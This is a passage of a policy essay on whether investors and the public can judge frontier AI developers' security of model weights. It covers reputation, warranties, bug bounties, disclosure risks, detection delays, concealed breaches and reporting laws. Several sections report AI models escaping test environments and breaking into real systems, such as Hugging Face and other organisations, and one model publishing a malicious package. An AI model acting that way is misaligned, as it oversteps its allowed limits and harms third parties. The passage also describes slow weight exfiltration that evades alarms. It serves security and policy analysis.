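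At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $1 billion every year is worth $20 billion today. A seller won't risk losing that for a one-off gain of $3 billion, but one that only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler therefore concluded that customers must pay a premium for quality they can't judge before buying.

Money a firm can't recover if its customers leave also acts as a kind of collateral. Klein and Leffler mention expensive signs, luxurious shopfronts and advertising, which show customers how much the firm is counting on future sales. Frontier developers have a great deal of this kind of money at stake. They could resell their chips, but they couldn't recover what they spent building their brands or training a model that nobody wants to buy.

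In Klein and Leffler's model, however, all customers know by the next period that the seller has cheated. They acknowledged that the premium would have to be higher if news travelled less well. Suppose that weak security saves a developer $1 billion a year, that discovery would cost it all its future profit, and that a developer with strong security never suffers this loss. Strong security pays if:

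yearly profit × yearly chance of discovery > interest rate × yearly saving

If outsiders always found out within a year, a yearly profit of just over $50 million would be enough at 5% interest. If the chance of discovery is 1.4% a year, the exposure gap in the earlier example, the developer needs a yearly profit of about $3.6 billion. That profit stream is worth about $71 billion today, the same as the penalty calculated earlier. A large and profitable company might have that much to lose, so reputation could work for some developers even when discovery is unlikely.

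It works less well for a company that cares mainly about the near future. At an interest rate of 20%, the yearly profit needed rises to about $14 billion. Klein and Leffler also point out that no premium can keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will stop trading. The firm will cheat in the last period, customers will expect this and refuse to pay extra, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. A developer that believed the next year would decide the race with its rivals might treat that year much like a last period.

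For reputation to work, somebody also has to withdraw their business when they learn the truth. Klein and Leffler were writing about qualities that customers discover through use, such as the taste of a hamburger. A theft of weights doesn't affect the service, so many customers would have little reason to leave. Investors and governments would have to do most of the punishing.

### Warranties as signals

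A seller can also make its claims more believable by agreeing to lose money if they prove false. Grossman's example is a lawyer who charges $1,000 for losing a case and $10,000 for winning it. A client can judge that offer more easily than a long account of the lawyer's past cases. A warranty works similarly, and it is a signal in the economic sense because it costs a seller more if its product fails more often. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common. He noted, for example, that burglar alarm companies didn't sell their customers theft insurance, though people could buy it elsewhere.

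Some security companies have since begun to offer something similar. The article *Cyber Warranties*, published by the computing society ACM, examined 15 warranties that came with security products. Ten covered only the repair or replacement of a defective product. The other five covered the consequences of an attack, but one of these was limited to ransoms, while four covered costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators. The limits ranged from $10,000 to $5 million, and none of the 15 covered regulatory fines or harm to third parties.

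The exclusions show which failures a seller won't pay for. A company that reviewed source code covered 122 listed vulnerabilities but excluded attacks that used unknown ones. A backup provider excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company covered only attacks by advanced, persistent groups, which left out the far more common ordinary attacks. *Cyber Warranties* concluded that the sellers accepted too little risk to fix the market, but that the terms could still stop them from exaggerating what their products do, at least to buyers who read the small print.

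A frontier developer could offer a warranty by agreeing to pay its investors, or a public fund, if anyone stole its weights. This would cost a developer with weak security more than one with strong security only if thefts came to light. Since the developer would usually be the one to discover a theft, the warranty would give it a reason not to look hard. If its terms resembled the source-code reviewer's, the warranty would exclude the undiscovered flaws that state attackers are best placed to exploit. Covering harm to third parties would be more convincing, because they would suffer most of the damage from a theft, but none of the 15 warranties did so.

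### Bug bounties as signals

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers who find and report security flaws. Unlike a warranty, it can reveal weaknesses before a thief exploits them and doesn't depend on anyone detecting a theft. Suppose a developer offers $100,000 for each serious flaw, and researchers would find five in a strong developer's systems and 50 in a weak one's. The offer would cost the strong developer $500,000 and the weak one $5 million. That difference could make the bounty a signal of good security, but both amounts are tiny compared with the billions at stake in reputation, so a weak developer could easily afford to make the same offer. It might even benefit more, because it has more flaws to fix.

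The size of the reward is therefore less informative than the rules and the results. Bounty programmes usually forbid researchers to bribe staff or break into buildings, both of which appear on RAND's list of ways to steal weights. The developer also generally decides which systems researchers may test and whether to publish what they find. It would put more of its reputation at risk if the bounty covered the systems holding the weights and let researchers publish their findings once it had fixed the flaws. Hacktron's bug-hunting break-in at OpenAI shows how bounties can produce public evidence of weakness. That evidence can also mislead, because a developer that invites no researchers may have a cleaner record despite worse security.

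### Which conditions frontier developers meet

The theory fits everyday security practices fairly well. A developer knows, or can easily find out, how many people have access to its weights, whether staff may keep copies on laptops, and when an outside team last tried to break in. Investors can reasonably assume that it knows, and someone with access to its systems could check the answers at modest cost. If a developer refuses to answer these questions even in private, investors have good reason to assume the worst. There are also few enough frontier developers that a large investor could ask them all the same questions.

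Those answers need regular updating, and they don't show whether the developer could resist a state attacker. The developer may not know either, and it can't simply pay someone to find out, because experts disagree about what the higher security levels require. Outsiders are aware of this uncertainty, so they can't treat silence as an admission of weakness. A developer that has privately learned of a serious weakness can therefore keep quiet and look the same as one that doesn't know whether it could resist an attack.

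In May 2025, Thiergart said that no frontier developer's actual security level was public, so unravelling had not even begun. If verification had been cheap and trustworthy, the most secure developer should have published its level, putting pressure on the next to follow. That level may well have been modest, but publishing it would still have helped, because a developer gains from disclosing whenever outsiders would otherwise confuse it with a worse one. The most secure developer probably stayed silent because it had no affordable way to prove its level, feared helping attackers, or doubted that anyone would reward disclosure.

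## The case that more disclosure would inform little or help attackers

A developer that can't measure its own security has little to disclose. Ian Grigg, who writes about the economics of security, argued that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. Others object that details of a developer's defences would help a foreign intelligence service more than they would help investors, so even a developer that can measure its security may have good reason to keep the results secret.

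### Sellers who know no more than buyers

Akerlof's theory depends on the owner of a used car knowing whether it is a lemon. Grigg (2008) argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security lack this knowledge about their own products. Software engineers call a product a silver bullet if its makers claim it is effective but have no rational way to support that claim.

In principle, the value of a security product is easy to calculate. A firm with a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion expects to lose $100 million a year, so a product that halves the chance is worth up to $50 million a year. If nobody knows whether the product cuts the chance by a half or by a twentieth, the firm can't tell whether it is worth up to $50 million a year or only up to $5 million.

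Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't show whether it does, because he might be dishonest or incompetent, and the next burglar will look for a different gap. The manufacturer can't check whether the alarm prevents burglaries either, because real burglars don't take part in its tests.

Grigg sorted markets by who is informed:

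| | Buyer knows the quality | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows the quality** | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller doesn't know** | Limes (insurance) | Silver bullets (security) |

In insurance, customers know more about their own risks than the insurer does. Grigg argued in a Financial Cryptography blog post, *We pluck the lemons; you get the plums* (2007), that a remedy that suits one kind of market may fail in another. The owner of a good used car can safely guarantee it because he knows it is good. A seller who doesn't know how good his products are can't judge which to guarantee, and even if he disclosed everything he knew, the buyer would still be uninformed.

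A frontier developer's place in the table depends on which part of its security is being assessed. Everyday practices, which the developer can easily check, belong with lemons, while resistance to a state's best attackers may belong with silver bullets. Grigg acknowledged that no product fits neatly into one box, and that critics might reject his distinction between lemons and silver bullets altogether.

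### Why firms copy one another's defences

When firms can't tell which security measures work, Grigg thought, they choose whatever protects them from blame. A breached firm loses what the thief takes and also gets bad publicity. The publicity hurts its competitors too, because nobody can tell whether they are any safer. Competitors respond by pointing out some difference between themselves and the victim, which Grigg called fingerpointing.

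Suppose three firms each use a different security product. If one suffers a breach, the other two can blame it for not buying the products they use. Only a firm with all three products can avoid this blame, so eventually every firm buys all three and the industry calls them best practice. If one firm then discovers a better but unfamiliar product, it has little reason to adopt the product, because it would pay more and stand out if a breach followed. Its competitors would rather ridicule the product than buy it.

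Nothing in this process makes firms settle on products that work, and attackers adapt to whatever becomes standard. US banking regulators began insisting on two-factor login in late 2004. Grigg writes that within a year, before the banks had agreed what to do, someone had spotted attacks that bypassed it from inside the customer's web browser.

Frontier developers fit this account only partly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, so such frameworks have become standard. But the developers' security promises still differ widely, which would not be the case if they had copied each other thoroughly. Under Grigg's model, a small group of firms should also change its habits more easily than a large one, because a new measure has to be worthwhile for every member.

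Grigg suggested asking security suppliers what they would most like to learn from competitors. A preference for threat data would count against his theory, while a preference for customer lists would support it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share threat information, which Meserole described to Congress, is mild evidence that developers do care about what works.

### How well companies know their own security

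A survey of large companies provides some evidence that they know little about their own security. For *The Value Of Corporate Secrets* (2010), Forrester Consulting questioned people in charge of security budgets at 305 organisations, each with more than 5,000 employees. The quarter with the most valuable information reported about 60 incidents in two years, including lost devices, thefts by employees and break-ins. The quarter with the least valuable information reported about 14. Yet the first group rated its security controls at 2.5 on average and the second at 2.6, on a scale that ran up to 3. The ratings were just as close when Forrester compared the companies with the most and fewest incidents, or the highest and lowest security spending.

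Forrester concluded that most companies don't know whether their security works, but the figures may have a more charitable explanation. A company with more to steal attracts more thieves, so it may suffer more incidents even if its controls are equally good. A company that monitors its systems well will also notice more incidents. Lost smartphones accounted for 11 of the average company's 40 incidents. Still, a company's opinion of its own controls revealed almost nothing about how many incidents it had suffered.

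Grigg discussed the survey in another post, Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010). He thought it confirmed that buyers of security products are uninformed, but conceded that it didn't show the same about sellers. To find out, a researcher could question sellers as well as buyers and check whether the sellers' claims matched the buyers' incidents. Grigg didn't expect Microsoft and RSA, which had commissioned the survey and sell security products themselves, to pay for such a study.

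This gap in the evidence matters less for frontier developers. A developer buys security products, but it is in the seller's position when it assures investors that its model weights are safe. Forrester's respondents were such insiders, with full access to their own companies' records, yet their confidence was a poor guide to their companies' security.

### What governments know and developers don't

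Developers know little about state attackers partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. A developer can test its defences against published attack methods, but not against those known only to intelligence services. Bengio and colleagues conclude that private companies may lack both the information and the resources to protect themselves adequately on their own.

Governments publish some of what they know. The three US agencies that warned about Chinese distillation in September 2026 described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). On December 8, 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies on defence (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against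 foreign threats*). A warning this general confirms that developers are targets, which they presumably assumed already, but doesn't explain how an attacker would get in.

A classified channel could carry more detail. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urges the US government to share intelligence with AI companies. Hersman (2026), who used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that a two-way channel still did not exist in July 2026. Hersman is mainly concerned with biological and similar weapons, but the same obstacles apply to weight security. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had given agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the NSA could run joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help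 vet staff, and help make data centres harder to break into. Attackers trained by an intelligence agency would test a developer's defences much better than Grigg's hired burglar.

Few people would hear what a developer learned this way. Hersman expects security clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to a small number of US citizens, and considers it unrealistic to spread sensitive intelligence widely within AI companies. A few cleared employees might therefore know of a serious weakness that they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues, let alone to investors. In Grigg's table, the developer would have moved from silver bullets to lemons. Grigg considered that progress, because economists know more remedies for lemons, but outsiders would be no better informed.

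Grigg's argument implies that a duty to publish information about security would do little good until someone produces that information. He wanted research into ways of measuring security, shared data about incidents, and payments to people who succeed in breaking in. He opposed official lists of best practice, warning that regulators who learn firms' private methods tend to combine them into a common framework and impose it on everyone. A law that made developers publish their security controls could lead to such a framework, while one that made them report incidents would add evidence about which controls fail.

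Organisations need frequent incidents to learn from them. Grigg contrasted Visa, which suffers millions of breaches a year and remains solid, with Barings, a bank that had one and collapsed. He advised organisations not to push attacks so far away that they can no longer see them. A developer can hardly apply that advice to its model weights, because it can't get a stolen copy back. It would have to learn from failed attempts and commissioned break-ins.

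### How details of defences could help an attacker

Foreign intelligence services can read anything a developer publishes for investors. Attackers study a target before they try to break in, and a full public account of its defences would give them some of the information they need. RAND's 2024 report on model weights accordingly lists keeping such details confidential among its measures for SL4.

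How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what it reveals. If a developer publishes the number of employees who can access its weights, investors learn something about how tightly it controls the weights, and attackers learn little. If it published the employees' names, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to bribe. If it listed the products that guard its network, the service would know which software to search for flaws.

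Grigg was suspicious of secrecy because he thought an impenetrable account of a firm's security makes a breach easier to hide and may not make one harder to carry out. A developer with poor security has a strong incentive to say that openness would help attackers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer is sincere.

### The risk from outside reviewers

A developer could show the details only to reviewers, but more people would then know its secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) examined this risk for outside evaluators of model capabilities in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators with deep access might learn how to bypass a model's safeguards, or infer parts of its design from its output probabilities. Without precautions, such access could also create opportunities to steal the weights. People who learn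 about a company's security architecture pose a further risk, and those who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think precautions common in other industries would reduce the danger. Companies can give reviewers temporary accounts, limit their access to what the task requires, record which files they open, and keep sensitive papers in a supervised room. The researchers conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, partly because companies already volunteer for assessments that no law requires. Those assessments are weak support for deeper access, since the researchers also complain that evaluators usually get limited access and little time. The precautions also take staff time that developers may not have.

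Reviewing a model's security also differs from evaluating the model, because a security reviewer may never need access to the weights but does need to know where the defences are weakest, which is the information an attacker would most want.

Forrester's survey gives a rough idea of how much risk outsiders add. Companies with the most valuable information worked with 168 outside parties on average, compared with 104 for those with the least valuable, and had six times as many incidents caused by outsiders. The number of outside parties explains little of this difference, because the first group had nearly four times as many of these incidents per party. One more outside firm would probably add little risk at a company that already works with over 100, unless that firm held a description of all the company's defences.

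A review may reduce the risk of theft at one developer and increase it at another. In the earlier example of quiet years, a weakly secured developer had an 8% chance each year of losing its weights, and a strongly secured one had a 1% chance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a review removes a quarter of the risk by finding flaws but adds half a percentage point because the reviewers might leak. The risk falls to 6.5% at the weakly secured developer and rises to 1.25% at the strongly secured one. The developer with better security would have an honest reason to refuse the review, so a refusal wouldn't prove it had something to hide.

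### Publishing a verdict without the details

Defenders of disclosure can reply that an assessor only needs to publish its verdict. Investors who trust the assessor want to know whether a developer has reached SL3, and they don't need a plan of its network. The models that Mitch and colleagues set out for RAND include an industry consortium that certifies companies and a government programme that authorises developers for federal use. Either could announce which developers had passed and keep the evidence confidential.

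But any verdict that helps investors compare developers' security also helps attackers find the weakest one. Publishing only the passes doesn't avoid this, because a foreign intelligence service can see which developers lack a certificate as easily as investors can.

Suppose two developers have equally valuable models, and a state's attack would succeed 80% of the time against one and 10% of the time against the other. A state that can't tell them apart chooses at random and succeeds 45% of the time. If verdicts on their security are published, the state attacks the weaker developer and succeeds 80% of the time. If that developer responds to its bad verdict by matching its rival's security, the success rate falls to 10%. Over ten years of equally frequent attacks, publication leads to fewer thefts if the weaker developer catches up in less than five years, and to more if it takes longer.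 Bengio and colleagues judge that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Publishing a bad verdict therefore looks much safer when it concerns something the developer can soon fix than when it concerns facilities or hardware supply chains.

The example probably exaggerates how much a verdict helps attackers. A capable intelligence service may already know which developer has the weakest security, because it can probe networks and recruit employees, which investors can't do. Such a service may also want a particular company's model, however well protected it is.

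Concern about attackers justifies limiting who sees the details, but not leaving developers unchecked. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends secure channels through which the US government could learn more about how companies protect their internal models. An assessor could also hold back a bad verdict until the developer has had time to fix the faults. Alternatively, a law could set one minimum level of security for every developer, and the public would be told only that all of them had met it. Neither attackers nor investors would then have a ranking to use, so investors couldn't reward a developer for exceeding the minimum, and any stronger protection against state attackers would depend on governments to require or fund it.

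## Whether a theft of model weights would become public

Outsiders would learn more about a developer's security from a confirmed theft than from any certificate. But they would hear about it from the developer only if the developer noticed the theft and chose to announce it. Otherwise the news would have to come from the thief, an insider or a government that knew. Ordinary companies often miss intruders or keep quiet about them. Journalists revealed two of the most relevant incidents at AI developers.

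### The known cases

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. But in March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. That leak became public because the leaker, unlike a spy, published the files.

The closest later case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers but isn't a frontier developer. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on October 6, and on October 24 intruders used a breach at a cloud provider to reach its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The company blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the first intrusion. On November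 9 it said that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts were affected (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights.

These were customers' models, so the case is only loosely comparable to the theft of a frontier model. But it shows how slowly the facts can emerge even when a company is disclosing an incident. Yang writes that Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had reached model data in its first notice, on October 9, and took a month to correct that. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard about the incident on November 2 and learned only on November 6 that intruders might have accessed customer data. Fireworks also had to answer to customers because it was holding their property, whereas a frontier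 developer owns its weights, so no customer would be waiting for a similar notice.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes some of the best figures on detection. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone found them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

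Mandiant also recorded who first raised the alarm:

| Who first raised the alarm | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| Another outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Victims learned of almost half of the intrusions only when someone else told them. A state that stole model weights would not send a ransom note, and warnings from third parties tend to come late. The median intrusion lasted 25 days when an outsider told the victim and nine days when the victim found it, according to longform.social, a secondary source for the Mandiant figures.

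Spies stay in networks longer partly because they hide where defenders don't look. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), they favour devices such as routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers plant on such devices, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they have deleted the records of how the break-in began. Some intruders also erase logs.

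A developer in that position might know that someone had broken in but not whether they had taken the weights. It could then truthfully say that it had "no evidence" of a theft. To judge that statement, outsiders would need to know how far back the developer's logs went and which machines they covered.

A long stay also makes it easier to move large files. RAND counted the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, but that advantage shrinks if the thief is patient. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours and might set off an alarm. An intruder with 122 days could copy them at 1.5 megabits per second, which is less than a high-definition video stream uses. An alarm triggered by sudden surges could miss this, but a strict limit on the total data leaving the system would stop it.

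Mandiant's figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true delays are probably longer, especially for espionage. But many of Mandiant's clients have weaker monitoring than a frontier developer can afford. The figures are a rough guide to how hard detection is, but they don't show how likely a particular developer would be to catch a thief.

### Warning signs that AI developers missed

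Frontier developers have a mixed record of noticing security problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

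OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later, on July 23, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). One of Anthropic's models had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and another had scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

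Neither incident involved stolen weights, and a company may watch its weights more closely than its test environments. But in some ways these incidents should have been easier to detect than a theft by a foreign intelligence service. The models belonged to the companies, and Anthropic had transcripts of what its models did. A spy would leave no transcript and would try to remove other traces.

Hugging Face did much better as the victim. It announced the intrusion within a week of detecting it, and said it had used AI for much of the detection and analysis (OODA Loop, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Better AI tools could therefore shorten the delays in Mandiant's figures, though attackers can use them too. Hugging Face still didn't learn immediately who was responsible, and OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell it (James, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, 2026).

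### Attacks that companies kept to themselves

A company that detects an attack may decide not to disclose it. Researchers can't count the attacks that stay secret, but they can study those that a company withheld and someone else later exposed. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) summarise their research on such attacks at listed US companies.

One study examined 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider found out. In the other 86, an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as too minor to matter.

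The researchers then compared how far share prices fell, after allowing for movements in the whole market, and used the fall as a measure of how serious each attack was:

| | Attacks the company disclosed | Attacks the company withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share price over about three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Fall over about a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |
| Average severity on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
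| Damage as a share of the company's value, where reported | 0.62% | 1.81% |

All four measures suggest that companies disclosed the milder attacks and hid the worse ones. The share-price evidence is the strongest. The difference in severity is small and could be due to chance, while the damage figures come from only 32 companies.

Part of the pattern may also come from how attacks are discovered. Serious attacks leave more victims and traces, so outsiders are more likely to find them. Even if companies hid mild and serious attacks equally often, the hidden attacks that outsiders exposed would tend to be the serious ones. Investors may also have punished the concealment in addition to the attack. When the researchers controlled for the damage that companies reported, withholding was still associated with an additional fall of about 2.3%, although that estimate is imprecise.

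The study also estimates how strongly investors must suspect a hidden attack before managers disclose one. It uses Dye's model, in which investors mark down a silent company slightly because it may be hiding something. A manager discloses an attack if the resulting loss would be no larger than that markdown. The study assumes that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would reveal. Disclosed losses averaged 0.72% over a month, so the largest was about 1.44%. Withheld attacks cost 3.56% on average. For silence to cost as much as disclosing a 1.44% loss, investors would have to think it about 40% likely that the company was hiding an attack (1.44 ÷ 3.56).

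That estimate depends heavily on the method. It could be as low as 20% without the assumption about how losses were spread, and it rises to 69% when companies' own damage figures are used instead of share prices. The logic still applies to frontier developers. As long as outsiders think a theft is unlikely, they barely lower their assessment of a developer that stays silent, so it has little to gain by admitting one.

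Some evidence suggests that frontier developers would be more open about attacks than the average company. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them (about 10 on average, compared with 14) and more weaknesses in their financial controls. They were also less likely to be in high-tech industries (9%, compared with 22%). Frontier developers are technology companies under close scrutiny, which should make concealment riskier.

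Outsiders have fewer ways to discover a theft of model weights than a theft of customer data. Customers and card companies exposed a breach at the retailer Target because they could see the fraud. The hackers who stole encrypted passwords from LinkedIn posted them online to get help decoding them. Stolen weights don't lead to fraud that customers would notice in their bank accounts, and a state that can run the model has no need to ask for help online.

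An intelligence agency that learned of the theft might not be free to disclose it, and law enforcement may not disclose it either. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face incident even after OpenAI had announced it. If a developer wants to keep a theft quiet, the news is therefore most likely to come from insiders or journalists.

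### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, and the story stayed out of the press for about 15 months.

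OpenAI clearly detected this intrusion, and the public didn't know about it because the company chose not to disclose it. According to the newspaper, executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't consider the incident a national security threat, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

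Their first reason would also apply to a theft of weights, since weights contain no customer's files. The second wouldn't apply if the developer suspected a state. A developer might also feel obliged to announce the theft of a whole model, even if it wouldn't announce the theft of some internal discussions. One case from 2023 can't establish how OpenAI would act now that its models are far more valuable and get more attention from governments. But it shows that a company's whole staff can know about an intrusion for over a year without the news becoming public.

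### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because the model was so skilled at finding security flaws. A small group of unauthorised users got access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private online forum whose members hunt for information about unreleased models.

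One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The group combined this person's access with information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It then guessed where to find the model online, based on what that revealed about Anthropic's habits. Its members used Mythos regularly until Bloomberg published the story on April 21, and reportedly still had access then.

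The people who gained access used a model that stayed on someone else's computers, and no report suggests that they copied its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's systems. That wording suggests it learned of the problem from journalists, though it doesn't rule out earlier suspicions. The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor.

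The public found out because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which no intelligence service would do. A security executive told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. He offered no evidence. A determined state could have found the same route, but it could also have been looking elsewhere. If a spy had used the contractor's access in the same way and told nobody, it is unclear whether Anthropic would have noticed.

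### The test incidents involving Irregular

Another set of incidents shows how much the timing of announcements can vary. In May 2026, Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, ran tests that were supposed to take place in a sealed environment. A misconfiguration left the environment connected to the internet, and models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems. Nobody stole any weights, so the case is relevant only to how quickly companies report what they know.

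Irregular told the developers in late July, and they made separate announcements over the next seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026) covered Meta's disclosure, and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covered Anthropic's last one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
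|---|---|
| May | Models break into real systems during Irregular's tests |
| Late July | Irregular tells the four developers |
| By July 31 | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| By August 6 | Meta discloses an incident |
| August | The Next Web identifies Irregular as the vendor behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| By September 10 | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| By September 18 | Google confirms that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems |

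Some of the delay may have been reasonable. A developer needs time to find out what its models did and to warn the organisations they broke into, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. The differences in timing are still informative because the four companies faced the same underlying problem and heard about it from Irregular at about the same time. An observer who checked in mid-August would have known about Meta's incident but not Google's, and might have concluded that Google had avoided the problem.

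The secret was also harder to keep because several companies shared it. Once Anthropic and Meta had spoken, journalists could look for a common supplier and ask its other clients. A theft from one developer would not give them those leads.

### How much a year of silence should reassure anyone

The absence of a reported theft is stronger evidence that none happened when a theft would have been more likely to become public. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone stole a developer's weights in the past year. If there was a theft, the developer had a 30% chance of detecting it, and a 30% chance of disclosing it once detected. Assuming that nobody else would reveal it, the chance that a theft would become public is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

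Out of 1,000 such years, 200 would include a theft, and the developer would announce 18 of those thefts. The observer would hear nothing in the other 982 years, 182 of which would include a theft. After a silent year, the chance of a theft is therefore 182 ÷ 982, or about 18.5%, which is only one and a half percentage points below the initial 20%.

More optimistic assumptions change the result less than one might expect:

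| Chance of detecting a theft | Chance of disclosing it once detected | Estimated chance of theft after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 75% | 16.2% |
| 30% | 100% | 14.9% |
| 52% | 75% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.5% |

The 52% is the share of Mandiant's cases in which the victim found the intruder first. The 75% comes from the study of US companies, which disclosed 143 of the 190 attacks they didn't dismiss as minor. Both figures are probably too high for a theft of weights by a state, because they leave out attacks nobody discovered. Even with these figures, a year with no publicly reported theft would reduce the estimated probability that one had occurred only from 20% to about 13%.

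If a developer disclosed every theft it found but detected only 30% of thefts, the estimate would still be 14.9%, because the developer can't disclose thefts it has missed. Silence would be really reassuring only if the developer were good at both detection and disclosure, and outsiders knew that it was.

Delays in disclosure weaken the evidence further. If only half of the thefts that eventually become public do so within the year, the chance of hearing about one in time falls to 4.5%, and the estimate after a silent year is 19.3%. Silence about a given year therefore becomes more reassuring as time passes. Possible reports from insiders, journalists or governments make silence stronger evidence. If they would expose a tenth of the thefts that the developer didn't announce, the estimate after a silent year, without delays, is 17.0% instead of 18.5%.

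A lower chance that a theft becomes public also weakens a developer's reasons to invest in security. The earlier example of quiet years assumed that one theft in five becomes public, which made the yearly chance of a publicly known theft 1.4 percentage points higher at weak developers than at strong ones. If only 9% become public, the difference falls to about 0.6 points. If security brings the developer no other private benefit, the penalty needed to justify spending $1 billion a year on it then rises from about $71 billion to about $159 billion.

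## Whether the law makes developers report a theft

A law that made developers report stolen weights could raise the chance that a theft becomes known. Several US and European laws already require companies to report security incidents, but each applies only to certain harms, companies or kinds of data.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American developer's best model. The developer earns several billion dollars a year and sells its services in Europe. Its security team discovers the theft a month later. The thief took no customer records and demanded no ransom, the service kept running, and nobody was physically hurt.

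In December 2026, no US law written for AI would require a developer to tell anyone about a theft. A European code of practice would require a report to regulators within five days if the developer had signed the code. US securities law would require a public announcement if the developer was a listed company and the theft was important enough to its investors.

### Why California's and New York's AI laws don't apply

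California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident. One is unauthorised access to, or copying of, model weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The hypothetical theft injured nobody, so it doesn't qualify. If the thief later used the model in an attack that killed someone, the developer would have to report the theft, but only once it discovered the connection.

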